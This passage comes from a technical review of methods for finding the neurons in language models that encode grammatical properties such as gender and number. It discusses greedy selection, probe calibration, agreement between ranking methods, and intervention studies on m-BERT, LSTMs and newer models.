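With k = 2, greedy selection returns neurons 3 and 1, which carry 0.69 bits. The best pair is neurons 1 and 2, which carry the full 1 bit. Greedy selection misses this pair because it picks neuron 3 first, and neuron 2 adds no information until neuron 1 has been selected. Antverg and Belinkov give this as one reason why greedy rankings get worse as they grow. In m-BERT, the first step compares every neuron, but the second compares only 767 of the 294,528 possible pairs, and later steps compare an even smaller share of the possible sets.

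The example also shows that a neuron's place on the list may mean little. Neuron 3 comes first, but after the third step it adds nothing. Neuron 4 comes last, although it is exactly as informative as neuron 3. If the two were near copies instead of exact ones, a different sample of words could reverse their places. Greedy selection is meant to leave out duplicates, so its list is a poor inventory of all the neurons that encode a property.

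A backward pass can correct some of greedy selection's mistakes. After the third step, the researcher tries removing each chosen neuron in turn. Removing neuron 3 does not lower the score, and it leaves the best pair. The researcher could also score all 294,528 pairs at the start, which is feasible with one trained probe. Neither method helps a linear probe use the same-sign pair from the first section, in which a word is feminine exactly when two neurons have the same sign. A more flexible probe could use that pair, but ordinary greedy selection would have no basis for adding the first of the two neurons, because it does not raise the score by itself.

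The shared weights of the latent-variable probe can also make greedy selection choose duplicates. Suppose ten neurons are all copies of neuron 3, and a linear probe is trained without penalties, with each copy present half the time. About five copies are usually present, so each one gets a small weight. With only one copy, the probe is underconfident and extracts 0.21 bits instead of 0.53. Adding a second copy raises the estimate to 0.37 bits, a third to 0.46, a fourth to 0.51 and a fifth to 0.53. These gains come entirely from correcting the underconfidence, but greedy selection counts them the same as new information. It could therefore fill the first few places with copies before choosing a neuron that adds new information.

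We don't know how often this happens in m-BERT. Both latent-variable studies of m-BERT selected their neurons from the final layer, where this is a reasonable worry because Fan and colleagues conclude that final-layer neurons in similar models are highly correlated. Retraining a probe for each of the ten best candidates at each step would guard against it. Selecting 50 neurons this way takes 500 small probes, instead of the 37,175 needed to test every remaining neuron at each step.

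### Choosing how many neurons to keep

Greedy lists are nested, so a run to 50 neurons also gives the lists for every smaller k. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues chose 50 to balance a small probe against a tight estimate of the mutual information, and Wang and colleagues also used 50 for BLOOM, to balance performance against computing time. The earlier latent-variable study compared languages on their top 30 neurons.

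A fixed k makes lists easy to compare, but what it means depends on the model and the property. Fifty neurons are 6.5 per cent of a layer in m-BERT and 2.4 per cent in the largest BLOOM model that Wang and colleagues probed. A property with two values may need only a few neurons, leaving the rest of the list close to arbitrary. Finnish case, with a dozen or more values, may need more than 50.

One way to choose the number of neurons is to compare lists of k and k + 1 neurons on words not used in the selection, measuring the difference in the log-probability of the correct value for each word. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits over 2,000 words, the standard error of the average gain is 0.3 / √2000 = 0.007 bits, so a gain below about 0.013 bits is hard to distinguish from zero. The real uncertainty is larger when many of the words share a lemma, because their errors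 tend to be correlated. A single small gain is also a weak reason to stop adding neurons, since a neuron may be useful only in combination with the one after it. It is safer to stop only after several steps in a row without a clear gain.

### The benchmark on random subsets

The main evidence for the latent-variable probe comes from a benchmark on m-BERT. Stańczak and colleagues used 29 language-property pairs: seven each in Arabic and Russian, five each in Finnish and Polish, three in Portuguese and two in English. For each subset size, they drew 100 random subsets of neurons and measured how well each probe predicted the property from them.

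The table gives the average normalised mutual information (NMI) by subset size for four probes: the Gaussian probe, two latent-variable probes (one for each sampling method), and a linear probe trained on all 768 neurons, with those outside the subset set to zero at test time.

| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
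| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

Conditional Poisson sampling did better than Poisson sampling on small subsets, which is consistent with it regularly training on them. It did no worse on large ones. The linear probe had negative NMI with up to 100 neurons.

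The order reverses on the full vector, where the linear probe leads by 0.78 to 0.71. This is expected because the linear probe's weights were fitted to exactly this input, while the latent-variable probes' weights had to work across different subsets of neurons. The ordinary linear probe is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether m-BERT encodes a property.

### Why the Gaussian probe is more accurate

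Measured by accuracy, the Gaussian probe was the best of the four up to 250 neurons:

| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Poisson | 66% | 73% | 78% | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| Poisson | 62% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Linear | 51% | 59% | 65% | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 80% | 84% | 88% | 88% | 87% |

With 50 neurons it was right for 80 per cent of words, compared with 73 per cent for the conditional Poisson probe, but its NMI was lower, at −1.20 compared with 0.18. Stańczak and colleagues attribute this contradiction to calibration. A probe is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives its predictions a probability of 80 per cent. Overconfidence lowers NMI but not accuracy.

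Calibration can account for a gap of this size. If two genders are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. A probe that is right 80 per cent of the time, but always gives its answer a probability of 99.95 per cent, has a surprisal of 11 bits on each mistake. Its cross-entropy is about 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 bits, so its NMI is about −1.2. A probe that is right 73 per cent of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 73 per cent, has an NMI of 0.16. Both results are close to those in the benchmark.

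If the first probe lowered its confidence to 80 per cent, its NMI would be 0.28, and it would beat the second on both measures. Rescaling a probe's log-odds by a single factor, fitted on validation words, can lower its confidence without changing its predictions. The benchmark does not include a Gaussian probe recalibrated in this way, so it does not show which probe extracts more from small subsets.

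The conditional Poisson and Gaussian probes were also closer than their average NMI suggests. The Gaussian probe's NMI at 50 neurons has a standard deviation of 2.82, so some very bad results pull its average down. The conditional Poisson probe had the higher NMI in only half of the comparisons at 10 neurons, 58 per cent at 50 and 99 per cent at 250. It beat the linear probe much more consistently, in at least 98 per cent of comparisons at every size from 10 to 500.

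### The price of sharing one set of weights

For six of the 29 pairs, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a probe from scratch for every random subset. The six were English number, Portuguese gender, Polish tense, Russian voice, Arabic case and Finnish tense. The average NMI was:

| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained for each subset | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
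| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Poisson | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The first row is lower than the others because its probe uses the same weights for every subset. At 50 neurons, the conditional Poisson probe reaches an NMI of 0.21, which is 58 per cent of the 0.36 that a retrained probe reaches. At 10 neurons, the figure is 40 per cent. The conditional Poisson probe's NMI also falls slightly between 500 neurons and the full vector, although true mutual information cannot fall when neurons are added.

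Stańczak and colleagues call the retrained probe an upper bound, but it only bounds what a linear probe can achieve. They also tried conditional Poisson probes with one or two hidden layers. On selected pairs, these raised NMI from 0.21 to 0.26 and 0.27 at 50 neurons, and from 0.74 to 0.80 at 500. A second hidden layer made almost no difference. For small subsets, sharing weights therefore appears to reduce performance more than using a linear probe does, so retraining a linear probe on the final list should help more than building a deeper shared one.

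### What random subsets leave untested

All these figures come from randomly drawn neurons, so they show how well each probe reads whatever subset it receives. They do not show which probe chooses the best neurons. Greedy selection only needs the probe to put candidate sets in the right order, and a probe with better estimates can still get the order wrong, as in this invented case:

| | Set A | Set B | Set C | Choice |
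| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMI with a retrained probe | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | C |
| Shared probe X | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | C |
| Shared probe Y | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.52 | B |

Probe Y is much closer to the retrained values on average, but probe X makes the right choice. A direct test would compute the rank correlation between the shared probe's scores and the retrained scores across many subsets. Stańczak and colleagues had both sets of scores for six pairs but report only the averages. They acknowledge a mismatch between their quantitative comparison and the aim of intrinsic probing, which is to find the part of the model that encodes a property. They consider it hard to evaluate systematically and without bias how well a probe achieves that aim.

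They also selected neurons greedily with each probe and plotted NMI against the number selected, averaged over the 29 pairs. The Gaussian probe was slightly ahead of the conditional Poisson probe for the first few neurons, but both latent-variable probes were far ahead of the Gaussian as more neurons were added. Conditional Poisson sampling did slightly better than Poisson sampling for about the first 20 neurons.

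The gender curves from the first section, which are flatter for Russian and Polish than for Arabic and Portuguese, come from the same procedure with the conditional Poisson probe. A curve's slope depends on its final height as well as on how widely the model spreads the information. Suppose one language's NMI reaches 0.3 with 10 neurons and levels off at 0.6, while another's reaches 0.2 and levels off at 0.4. The second curve is flatter, but both languages have half of their readable information in the first 10 neurons. Dividing each curve by the NMI of a probe trained on the full vector would separate the two effects and test dispersion better than the raw slopes do.

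### Separating the ranking from the probe

When each probe scores its own ranking, a high score can come from a good ranking or a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov identified this confusion as a general flaw in how researchers had compared rankings. The invented accuracies below show how it can mislead. Ranking G comes from classifier G, and ranking L from classifier L.

| | Ranking G | Ranking L | Random ranking |
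| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier G | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Classifier L | 78% | 82% | 65% |

Both classifiers do better with ranking L than with ranking G. The usual comparison, 88 per cent against 82, favours ranking G because classifier G is stronger. Even with random neurons, classifier G does better than classifier L does with its own ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov ran this kind of crossed comparison in 156 settings, each a combination of a language, a property and one of three layers of m-BERT. They paired two classifiers, the Gaussian probe and a linear one, with seven rankings of the neurons. Three rankings came from the Gaussian probe, the linear classifier's weights and Probeless, which uses the differences between means. Three more reversed these, putting the supposedly worst neurons first, and the last was random. They tested each of the 14 combinations with up to 150 neurons.

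In almost half of the settings, the results were as one would hope. Every proper ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed ranking. In the other settings, differences between the classifiers outweighed differences between the rankings:

- In some, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear classifier with its own proper ranking. Most of the part-of-speech settings were of this kind. Pronouns, determiners and other function words form small closed sets, so a classifier can do well by memorising them, as the Gaussian probe tends to do.
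- In others, the Gaussian classifier broke down as neurons were added, and the linear classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian classifier with its proper one.

Holding the classifier fixed makes the rankings easier to compare. Each classifier was significantly more accurate with proper rankings than with random ones, and with random rankings than with reversed ones, so all three methods find informative neurons. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights for small sets of neurons, but less accurate for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian method picks out a few informative neurons well but misses many others. They suggest two causes: the search is greedy, and the probe models neurons poorly when their activations are not Gaussian.

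The latent-variable method shares the first cause but avoids the second. The crossed design matters for the m-BERT benchmark because Stańczak and colleagues gave their linear baseline greedy selection instead of the weight-based ranking its inventors used. Even the greedy curves therefore don't test whether the latent-variable list is better than a list sorted by weights.

### Agreement between methods

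No one knows the true set of gender neurons in a real model, so a ranking can't be checked against it. Fan and colleagues proposed using agreement between methods instead, hypothesizing that neurons that several methods find are more informative than those that only one finds. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R: Probeless, intersection over union (IoU), the Gaussian probe, and linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net).

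Their first measure is the average overlap between a method's top neurons and those of each other method, where overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number on either list. The second, NeuronVote, combines the methods' rankings by giving a neuron more points the higher the methods place it, then measures each method's overlap with the combined list. The table gives results for English parts of speech in BERT. Its accuracy figures come from a separate linear classifier trained on each method's top 30 neurons to recognise one part of speech at a time, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

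| Ranking | Accuracy with 30 neurons | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 probe | 95% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| L1 probe | 93% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Probeless | 92% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| IoU | 91% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Elastic net | – | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian | – | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Random | 81% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An average overlap of 0.27 would mean that two lists of 50 have about 21 neurons in common, compared with about three by chance. The closest methods were Probeless and the elastic net, which shared up to 66 per cent of their top neurons, although Probeless uses only averages and the elastic net trains a classifier. Antverg and Belinkov also found more agreement than chance predicts. In every setting, the three rankings in their study shared more than 1.7 neurons, the average for three random lists of 100 (100³ / 768²).

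In the table, the L2 probe scores best on accuracy and Probeless scores best on agreement. Fan and colleagues distrust the accuracy results because a linear classifier may favour rankings that come from linear classifiers. The objection is fair, but agreement has a similar bias. Three of the six methods are versions of one linear probe, and the L1 and elastic net versions shared up to 64 per cent of their neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of methods that always produce similar lists can outweigh the rest, and that a method that finds a different set of neurons will score badly.

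MeanSelect, introduced as an example of a new method, modifies Probeless by dividing each difference in means by the neuron's range of activations. This addresses the bias of Probeless towards neurons with large activations. Yet MeanSelect scored lower than Probeless on NeuronVote in all three BERT layers tested (0.46, 0.48 and 0.40, against 0.50, 0.55 and 0.52). We cannot tell from these scores whether MeanSelect chose worse neurons or the other methods share the bias of Probeless.

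The Gaussian probe's low agreement is also ambiguous. Fan and colleagues connect it with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that this probe memorises, but a greedy method should disagree with Probeless even when it works perfectly. In the four-neuron example, Probeless would rank the identical neurons 3 and 4 side by side, while greedy selection would put one first and the other last. Low agreement is a reason to examine the neurons on which the methods differ. If those neurons are strongly correlated with neurons on the other lists, the disagreement may be harmless.

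Agreement also depends on the layer. In BERT, the elastic net's NeuronVote score fell from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while Probeless's score fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Fan and colleagues attribute this to correlated neurons in the last layer. The list of neurons that a latent-variable probe selects may therefore be more stable in an earlier layer than in the final one.

### Random neurons as a baseline

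High accuracy from a short list of neurons is weak evidence that the list is special, because random neurons can also do well. In the last row of the table, 30 random neurons out of 768 gave 81 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and 100 random neurons gave 92 per cent. In the m-BERT benchmark, a probe retrained on 50 random neurons similarly removed 36 per cent of the uncertainty on average. A list should therefore be judged by its margin over random lists of the same size. For example, the L2 probe's top 30 neurons had an error rate of 5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for 30 random neurons. This margin shrinks as the lists grow, to 98 per cent accuracy against 92 at 100 neurons, so small lists give a more informative comparison.

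*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* applies this baseline to newer models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The study trained its probes on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. To select neurons, it joined the representations from all layers and increased an L1 penalty until only the desired number of weights remained nonzero. The strictest setting left about 10 neurons. The study then discarded those weights and trained a new L2 probe on the selected neurons alone. For comparison, it trained the same kind of probe on 30 random sets of the same size.

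This design avoids two of the problems above, which makes the selected neurons' advantage over random ones more convincing. The random sets get a newly trained probe, just as the selected ones do, so a difference in their scores cannot come from weights that suit only one set. The test sentences come from benchmarks that linguists built rather than from the artificially damaged text used for selection, which makes it harder for neurons that merely detect shuffled words to score well.

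The comparison could be stricter in two ways. The study reports only the average of the 30 random sets, so readers can't tell how often a random set does as well as the selected one. If the selected set beat all 30, the probability of this happening by chance would be at most 1 in 31. The random sets also come from all layers, whereas the selected neurons are concentrated in the last one, so some of their advantage may come from the layer rather than the particular neurons. Drawing random sets that match the selected set's number of neurons in each layer would separate the two effects.

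### Tests of the latent-variable ranking

These checks have mostly left out the latent-variable method. Neither Antverg and Belinkov nor Fan and colleagues included it among their rankings. The three studies that select neurons with it (Stańczak and colleagues; Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues; and Wang and colleagues) report neither a crossed comparison with other rankings and classifiers nor how much the list of neurons changes when the probe is retrained with a different random seed. I know of no such tests by other researchers either.

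Repeating the training matters because the seed affects the initial weights, the order of the words, the words set aside for early stopping and every subset the sampler draws. With REINFORCE and only five draws per word, sampling the subsets adds considerable noise. Near-duplicate neurons make the list more sensitive to this noise, since a tiny change in the weights can decide which of them greedy selection picks.

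Some indirect evidence suggests that the lists are not just noise. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues trained separate probes for different languages, and the lists for many language pairs overlapped significantly more than random lists would. Unstable selection would tend to hide such overlap. But a neuron that helps with the probe's confidence or has unusually large activations could appear on many lists without encoding the property, so overlap between languages can't replace repeating the selection within one language.

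Without this check, changes in overlap are also harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues saw the overlap between languages almost disappear at certain points in BLOOM's training, and they acknowledge that this could be an artefact of variance. Running several seeds per checkpoint would show how much two neuron lists differ for the same language and checkpoint, which would give a baseline for judging a drop in overlap between languages.

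### A checklist for a selected list

1. Give the probe an intercept, and confirm that with no neurons it predicts the frequencies of the values.
2. Plot NMI against k on words that played no part in selection, and choose k from the curve unless a comparison requires a fixed number.
3. Try removing each selected neuron. Drop those whose removal costs nothing, and look for near-duplicates that selection left out.
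4. Train a new probe on the final list, and report its NMI instead of the shared probe's.
5. Report accuracy as well. If accuracy is high and NMI is low or negative, recalibrate the probe before drawing conclusions about the neurons.
6. Train the same new probe on at least 30 random lists of the same size from the same layer, and report their range as well as their average.
7. Test the list with a second type of classifier, alongside a reversed ranking and at least one ranking from another method.
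8. Repeat the training and selection with at least five seeds and with resampled training words. Report how often each neuron appears, and treat those that appear only once or twice as interchangeable with others.
9. Where methods disagree, check whether the neurons on one list are correlated with those on the other.
10. Run an intervention before claiming that the model uses the selected neurons.

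## Testing whether the model uses the selected neurons

A probe can read a property from neurons that have no effect on the model's output. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are both +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and the next layer multiplies neuron 1 by 2 and neuron 2 by 0. Either neuron alone is enough to identify the gender, so no ranking based only on representations can tell them apart. Switching neuron 1 from +1 to −1 changes the next layer's weighted input by 4, but switching neuron 2 changes nothing, so the model does not use neuron 2.

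Transformers probably contain a lot of unused information like this. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so information can remain in a representation after the model no longer needs it. Nouns of different genders also differ in meaning and spelling, and neurons that encode those differences can correlate with gender even if the model doesn't use them for agreement.

An intervention can tell the two neurons apart. The researcher runs a sentence through the model up to some layer, alters the top-ranked neurons, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the original. If the model uses the neurons for gender, *blanca* ("white", feminine) should become the masculine *blanco* rather than an unrelated word.

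### Zeroing neurons and shifting them

Antverg and Belinkov ran this test on m-BERT with English, Spanish and French. They altered the neurons of every word that had the property, at layer 2, 7 or 12, and recorded which word the model then predicted in each position. They did not mask any words, so the unaltered model could normally reproduce its input.

They used two measures. The error rate is the share of words that the model gets wrong after the intervention. The correct-lemma-wrong-value score (CLWV) is the share of all predictions that keep the word's lemma but change the value of the property. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts towards CLWV, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not.

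They also compared two ways of altering neurons. Zeroing, or ablation, sets the chosen neurons to zero. Shifting moves each neuron towards its average for another value:

new rⱼ = rⱼ + αⱼ (q(v′)ⱼ − q(v)ⱼ)

Here v is the word's actual value, v′ is the value to change it to, and q(v) is the average representation of words with value v, as in Probeless. The coefficient αⱼ decreases on a logarithmic scale from β for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the bottom-ranked one. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 and chose 8, because lower values rarely changed the property and higher ones caused more unrelated errors.

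The two methods gave very different results. For Spanish gender at layer 2, zeroing the top 50 Probeless neurons gave an error rate of 1 per cent and a CLWV of 0, while shifting 50 neurons from the same ranking gave an error rate of 49 per cent and a CLWV of 37 per cent. Even perfect control over gender would not give a CLWV of 100 per cent, because a noun such as *mesa* ("table") has no masculine form. The words that can switch gender are mostly articles and adjectives, so 37 per cent may be much of what was possible.

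In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, and 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if". With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, it mostly predicted stray punctuation. In some settings, starting with the neurons ranked worst gave better results than starting with those ranked best.

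The model may still use the top-ranked neurons despite this result. Zeroing them tests whether the model needs them, and because the word itself is in the input, the other neurons may be enough to identify it, including its gender. To test whether the top-ranked neurons can change the output, we can shift their values instead.

Zero is also not a neutral value. If a neuron averages 5 for feminine words and 3 for masculine ones, setting it to zero puts every word below even the masculine average. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) points out that setting a unit to zero does not necessarily switch off its function. Replacing the neuron's value with its overall average, here 4, would come closer to removing the gender information.

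### Why the best ranking for probing is not the best for intervention

The table gives CLWV in m-BERT for three rankings, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets. Antverg and Belinkov took each score at the point where adding neurons no longer raised it by at least 5 per cent.

| | Linear weights | Gaussian | Probeless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
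| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

They tested 24 combinations of language, property and layer. Probeless had the highest score in 19 and the linear ranking in the other five. The results were closer in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless led in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties. The Gaussian ranking never came first in either model, although it was the best of the three for probing with small sets of neurons.

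Redundancy can explain the reversal. Suppose ten neurons are copies of one another, each +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and the next layer adds them up. A feminine word gives a sum of 10, and making that sum negative requires switching most of the copies to −1. The Gaussian method's greedy selection tends to take only one copy, because one is enough for the probe, and switching it only reduces the sum to 8. Probeless ranks all ten copies side by side, and switching them all brings the sum to −10.

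The comparison also favours Probeless by construction. For a property with two values, the shift moves each neuron in proportion to its Probeless score, so the Probeless list moves the representation further than any other list of the same length. This fits the finding that Probeless neurons also caused more errors overall. It also means that a reversed Probeless list, which had no effect on the output, hardly moves the representation. A fairer comparison would scale the shifts so that every list moves the representation by the same distance. The results show that Probeless neurons are effective for steering m-BERT, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of their advantage comes from the choice of neurons.

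### Erasing the number that BERT uses for agreement

Antverg and Belinkov started from rankings and then tested them, whereas Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, began with a task that a model cannot do without the property. They masked the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether an English BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. For example, it should prefer "goes" to "go" in "The boy that holds the keys [verb] to the movies". They then erased grammatical number from the subject or from the masked verb's position and measured the drop in accuracy.

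To erase number, they trained a linear probe with weights θ and removed the component of each representation that lies along θ:

r′ = r − θ (θ · r) / (θ · θ)

For example, if θ = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1), the result is (0.8, −0.6), which makes the probe's weighted sum zero. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could recover grammatical number. Zeroing a single neuron is the special case in which θ has only one nonzero entry. In general, the method changes every coordinate a little, so it shows that the model uses some direction in the representation but doesn't identify specific neurons.

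Accuracy fell when Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from the subject at any layer up to the eighth, but not at later layers. Erasing it from the verb's position lowered accuracy only after layer 9. A linear probe could read number from nouns almost perfectly at every layer, so in the last few layers the subject's number is still readable but has no influence on the verb.

For the final layer, this follows from BERT's design. The model predicts each word from the final representation at that word's own position, and doesn't use that representation to predict any other word. The neurons on the latent-variable lists come from this layer, so altering them could change the word itself, but not its agreement with any other word in the sentence.

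Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions learned from verbs did no harm at the subject, and erasing those learned from nouns had little effect at the verb. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number almost perfectly for both, but erasing its directions had a large effect only at the subject. A probe that pools parts of speech can therefore be accurate on verbs and still miss the encoding that the model uses for them.

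### Learning which neurons to overwrite

De Cao and colleagues searched directly for neurons that change the output. They studied a language model built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word, with 1,300 hidden units. Their method learns a mask m, which selects units, and a vector b of replacement values. It replaces a hidden state h with

(1 − m) × h + m × b

where the multiplication is entry by entry and each entry of m is 0 or 1. Training adjusts m and b to minimise the ratio between the probability of the verb form that the model originally preferred and that of the other form. The intervention succeeds if the ratio falls below 1, so that a singular verb becomes plural or the reverse.

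A penalty limits the number of units in the mask. Another term keeps the model's predictions at every position close to the originals in KL divergence. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, De Cao and colleagues trained it with random values from 0 to 1, including exactly 0 and 1, and rounded them afterwards.

Overwriting about five units at the subject switched the verb in 88.8 per cent of cases. Overwriting an average of 3.3 units at every word before the verb switched it in 99.3 per cent. The result was similar in five newly trained copies of the model, where overwriting an average of 4.7 units switched the verb in an average of 88.7 per cent of cases. All the sentences came from templates with 20 nouns and 15 verbs, so natural text might require more units.

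The method finds different units depending on where it intervenes. When it intervened at every word, it selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44 per cent of them. These are the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues had found by zeroing units one at a time. When it intervened only at the subject, it selected neither unit in any of ten runs. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units found at the subject start a memory of number that other units then hold.

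The mask resembles the subset in the latent-variable probe, since both methods learn a distribution over sets of neurons by gradient ascent or descent. But the subsets mean different things:

| | Latent-variable probe | Learned mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training objective | A high probability for the correct label | A switch in the model's preferred verb form |
| Neurons in the subset | The probe receives their values | The method overwrites them with learned values |
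| Neurons outside it | The probe receives zeros | They keep their values |
| Control over size | Greedy selection up to a fixed k | A penalty during training |
| What a good subset shows | A probe can read the property from it | Overwriting it changes the output |

A researcher could adapt the latent-variable method by replacing the probe's log-probability with the model's own log-probability of the switched word after an intervention on the sampled subset of neurons. Every sample would then need a pass through the remaining layers, so making up for noisy gradients with more samples would take a lot of compute. De Cao and colleagues tried REINFORCE, the latent-variable probe's estimator, on their own objective. It took 3.6 hours to find six units that switched 87.6 per cent of verbs. Their smoother method took half an hour to find 4.3 units on average, which switched 92.3 per cent.

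*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) used a related technique, causal mediation analysis, to measure how individual neurons in transformers affect agreement. It found that agreement involves similarly sparse sets of neurons in monolingual and multilingual models, and that behavioural tests of masked models such as BERT obscure how sensitive their neurons are to agreement.

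### Ablation in newer models

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are coordinates of the layers' outputs, the same kind of neuron that intrinsic probing selects. For each of the 67 syntactic phenomena in the BLiMP benchmark, they compared every unit's absolute activation at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selected the 1 per cent of units with the largest statistical difference. This method would miss a unit whose activation is 2 after grammatical sentences and −2 after ungrammatical ones, because the absolute values are the same.

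The researchers selected units on half of the sentence pairs, set them to zero and tested each model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The average drop for individual models ranged from 0.76 points for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.91 for Gemma-3-4B. These averages cover all 67 phenomena, many of which do not involve agreement. The selected units clearly mattered in Gemma, but the drop in DeepSeek was smaller than the average for random units.

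On average, subject–verb, determiner–noun and anaphor agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with the other kinds of agreement, and 6 to 8 per cent with other phenomena.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also measured how reliably their method selected units. The lists it produced from two halves of the data overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, depending on the phenomenon. But the phenomena with the most stable lists did not show significantly larger drops in accuracy, so a stable list can still consist of neurons that the model hardly uses.

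Even if removing the selected neurons lowers performance more than removing random units, it is also unclear whether those neurons serve one property or many. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this for circuits, the sets of model parts that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. The study covered five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, but not grammar. For each task, it compared the damage from zeroing the task's own circuit with the damage from zeroing other tasks' circuits.

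With one of Li and Subramani's two selection methods, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks showed a difference of only 0.7 points of accuracy. Circuits made of individual MLP units were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. For each task, Li and Subramani kept the units that appeared in at least half of the examples, and in the median case these made up only 3.9 per cent of a single example's circuit. If grammatical properties behave similarly, a fixed list of 50 gender neurons could leave out most of the neurons that matter for a particular word. These tasks alone can't establish that, but an intervention study could check it by reporting results for each word as well as the average.

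### Neurons for the gender of people

Two studies from May 2026 intervened on "gender neurons" inside the MLP layers, where "gender" means how English text refers to women and men. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the results are not direct evidence about the neurons that encode *casa* as feminine. They do show how an intervention can damage information close to its target.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguished factual gender, as in "woman" and "she", from stereotypes, as in "nurse" and "she". They identified the MLP units that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 50 units had these effects on average probabilities:

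| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected word, stereotype prompts | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Opposite gender, stereotype prompts | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Neutral word, stereotype prompts | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Expected word, factual prompts | 91.5% | 79.9% |

Zeroing the neurons had the intended effect on the stereotype prompts, where the model moved towards neutral words such as "they" and "person", but it had a harmful side effect on the factual prompts. Veloso and Schütze conclude that the two kinds of gender are so entangled that zeroing neurons is an unreliable way to remove bias. A study of grammatical gender needs a similar check on related properties.

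In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) identified separate feminine, masculine and neutral units in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They asked each model to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms and masked the units for the other two. The share of gendered or neutral words in the output changed by less than one percentage point in every case. When they masked units chosen by two earlier methods, the share changed by up to ten points, often in the wrong direction.

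The prompt already specified the target form, so the mask could add little. Human judges still found the intended gender in about 97 per cent of outputs, compared with 86 per cent without masking. The method of You and colleagues is therefore more selective than its rivals, but the small changes in wording are weak evidence that these units control gender on their own.

### How interventions can mislead

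A strong effect may come from activations that never occur in normal use. For example, a neuron might average 0.6 for feminine words and −0.4 for masculine ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it is the top-ranked neuron, a shift with β = 8 changes its activation by −8. A feminine word with an activation of 0.6 ends up at −7.4, 14 standard deviations below the masculine average. A coefficient of 1 would have moved it to that average.

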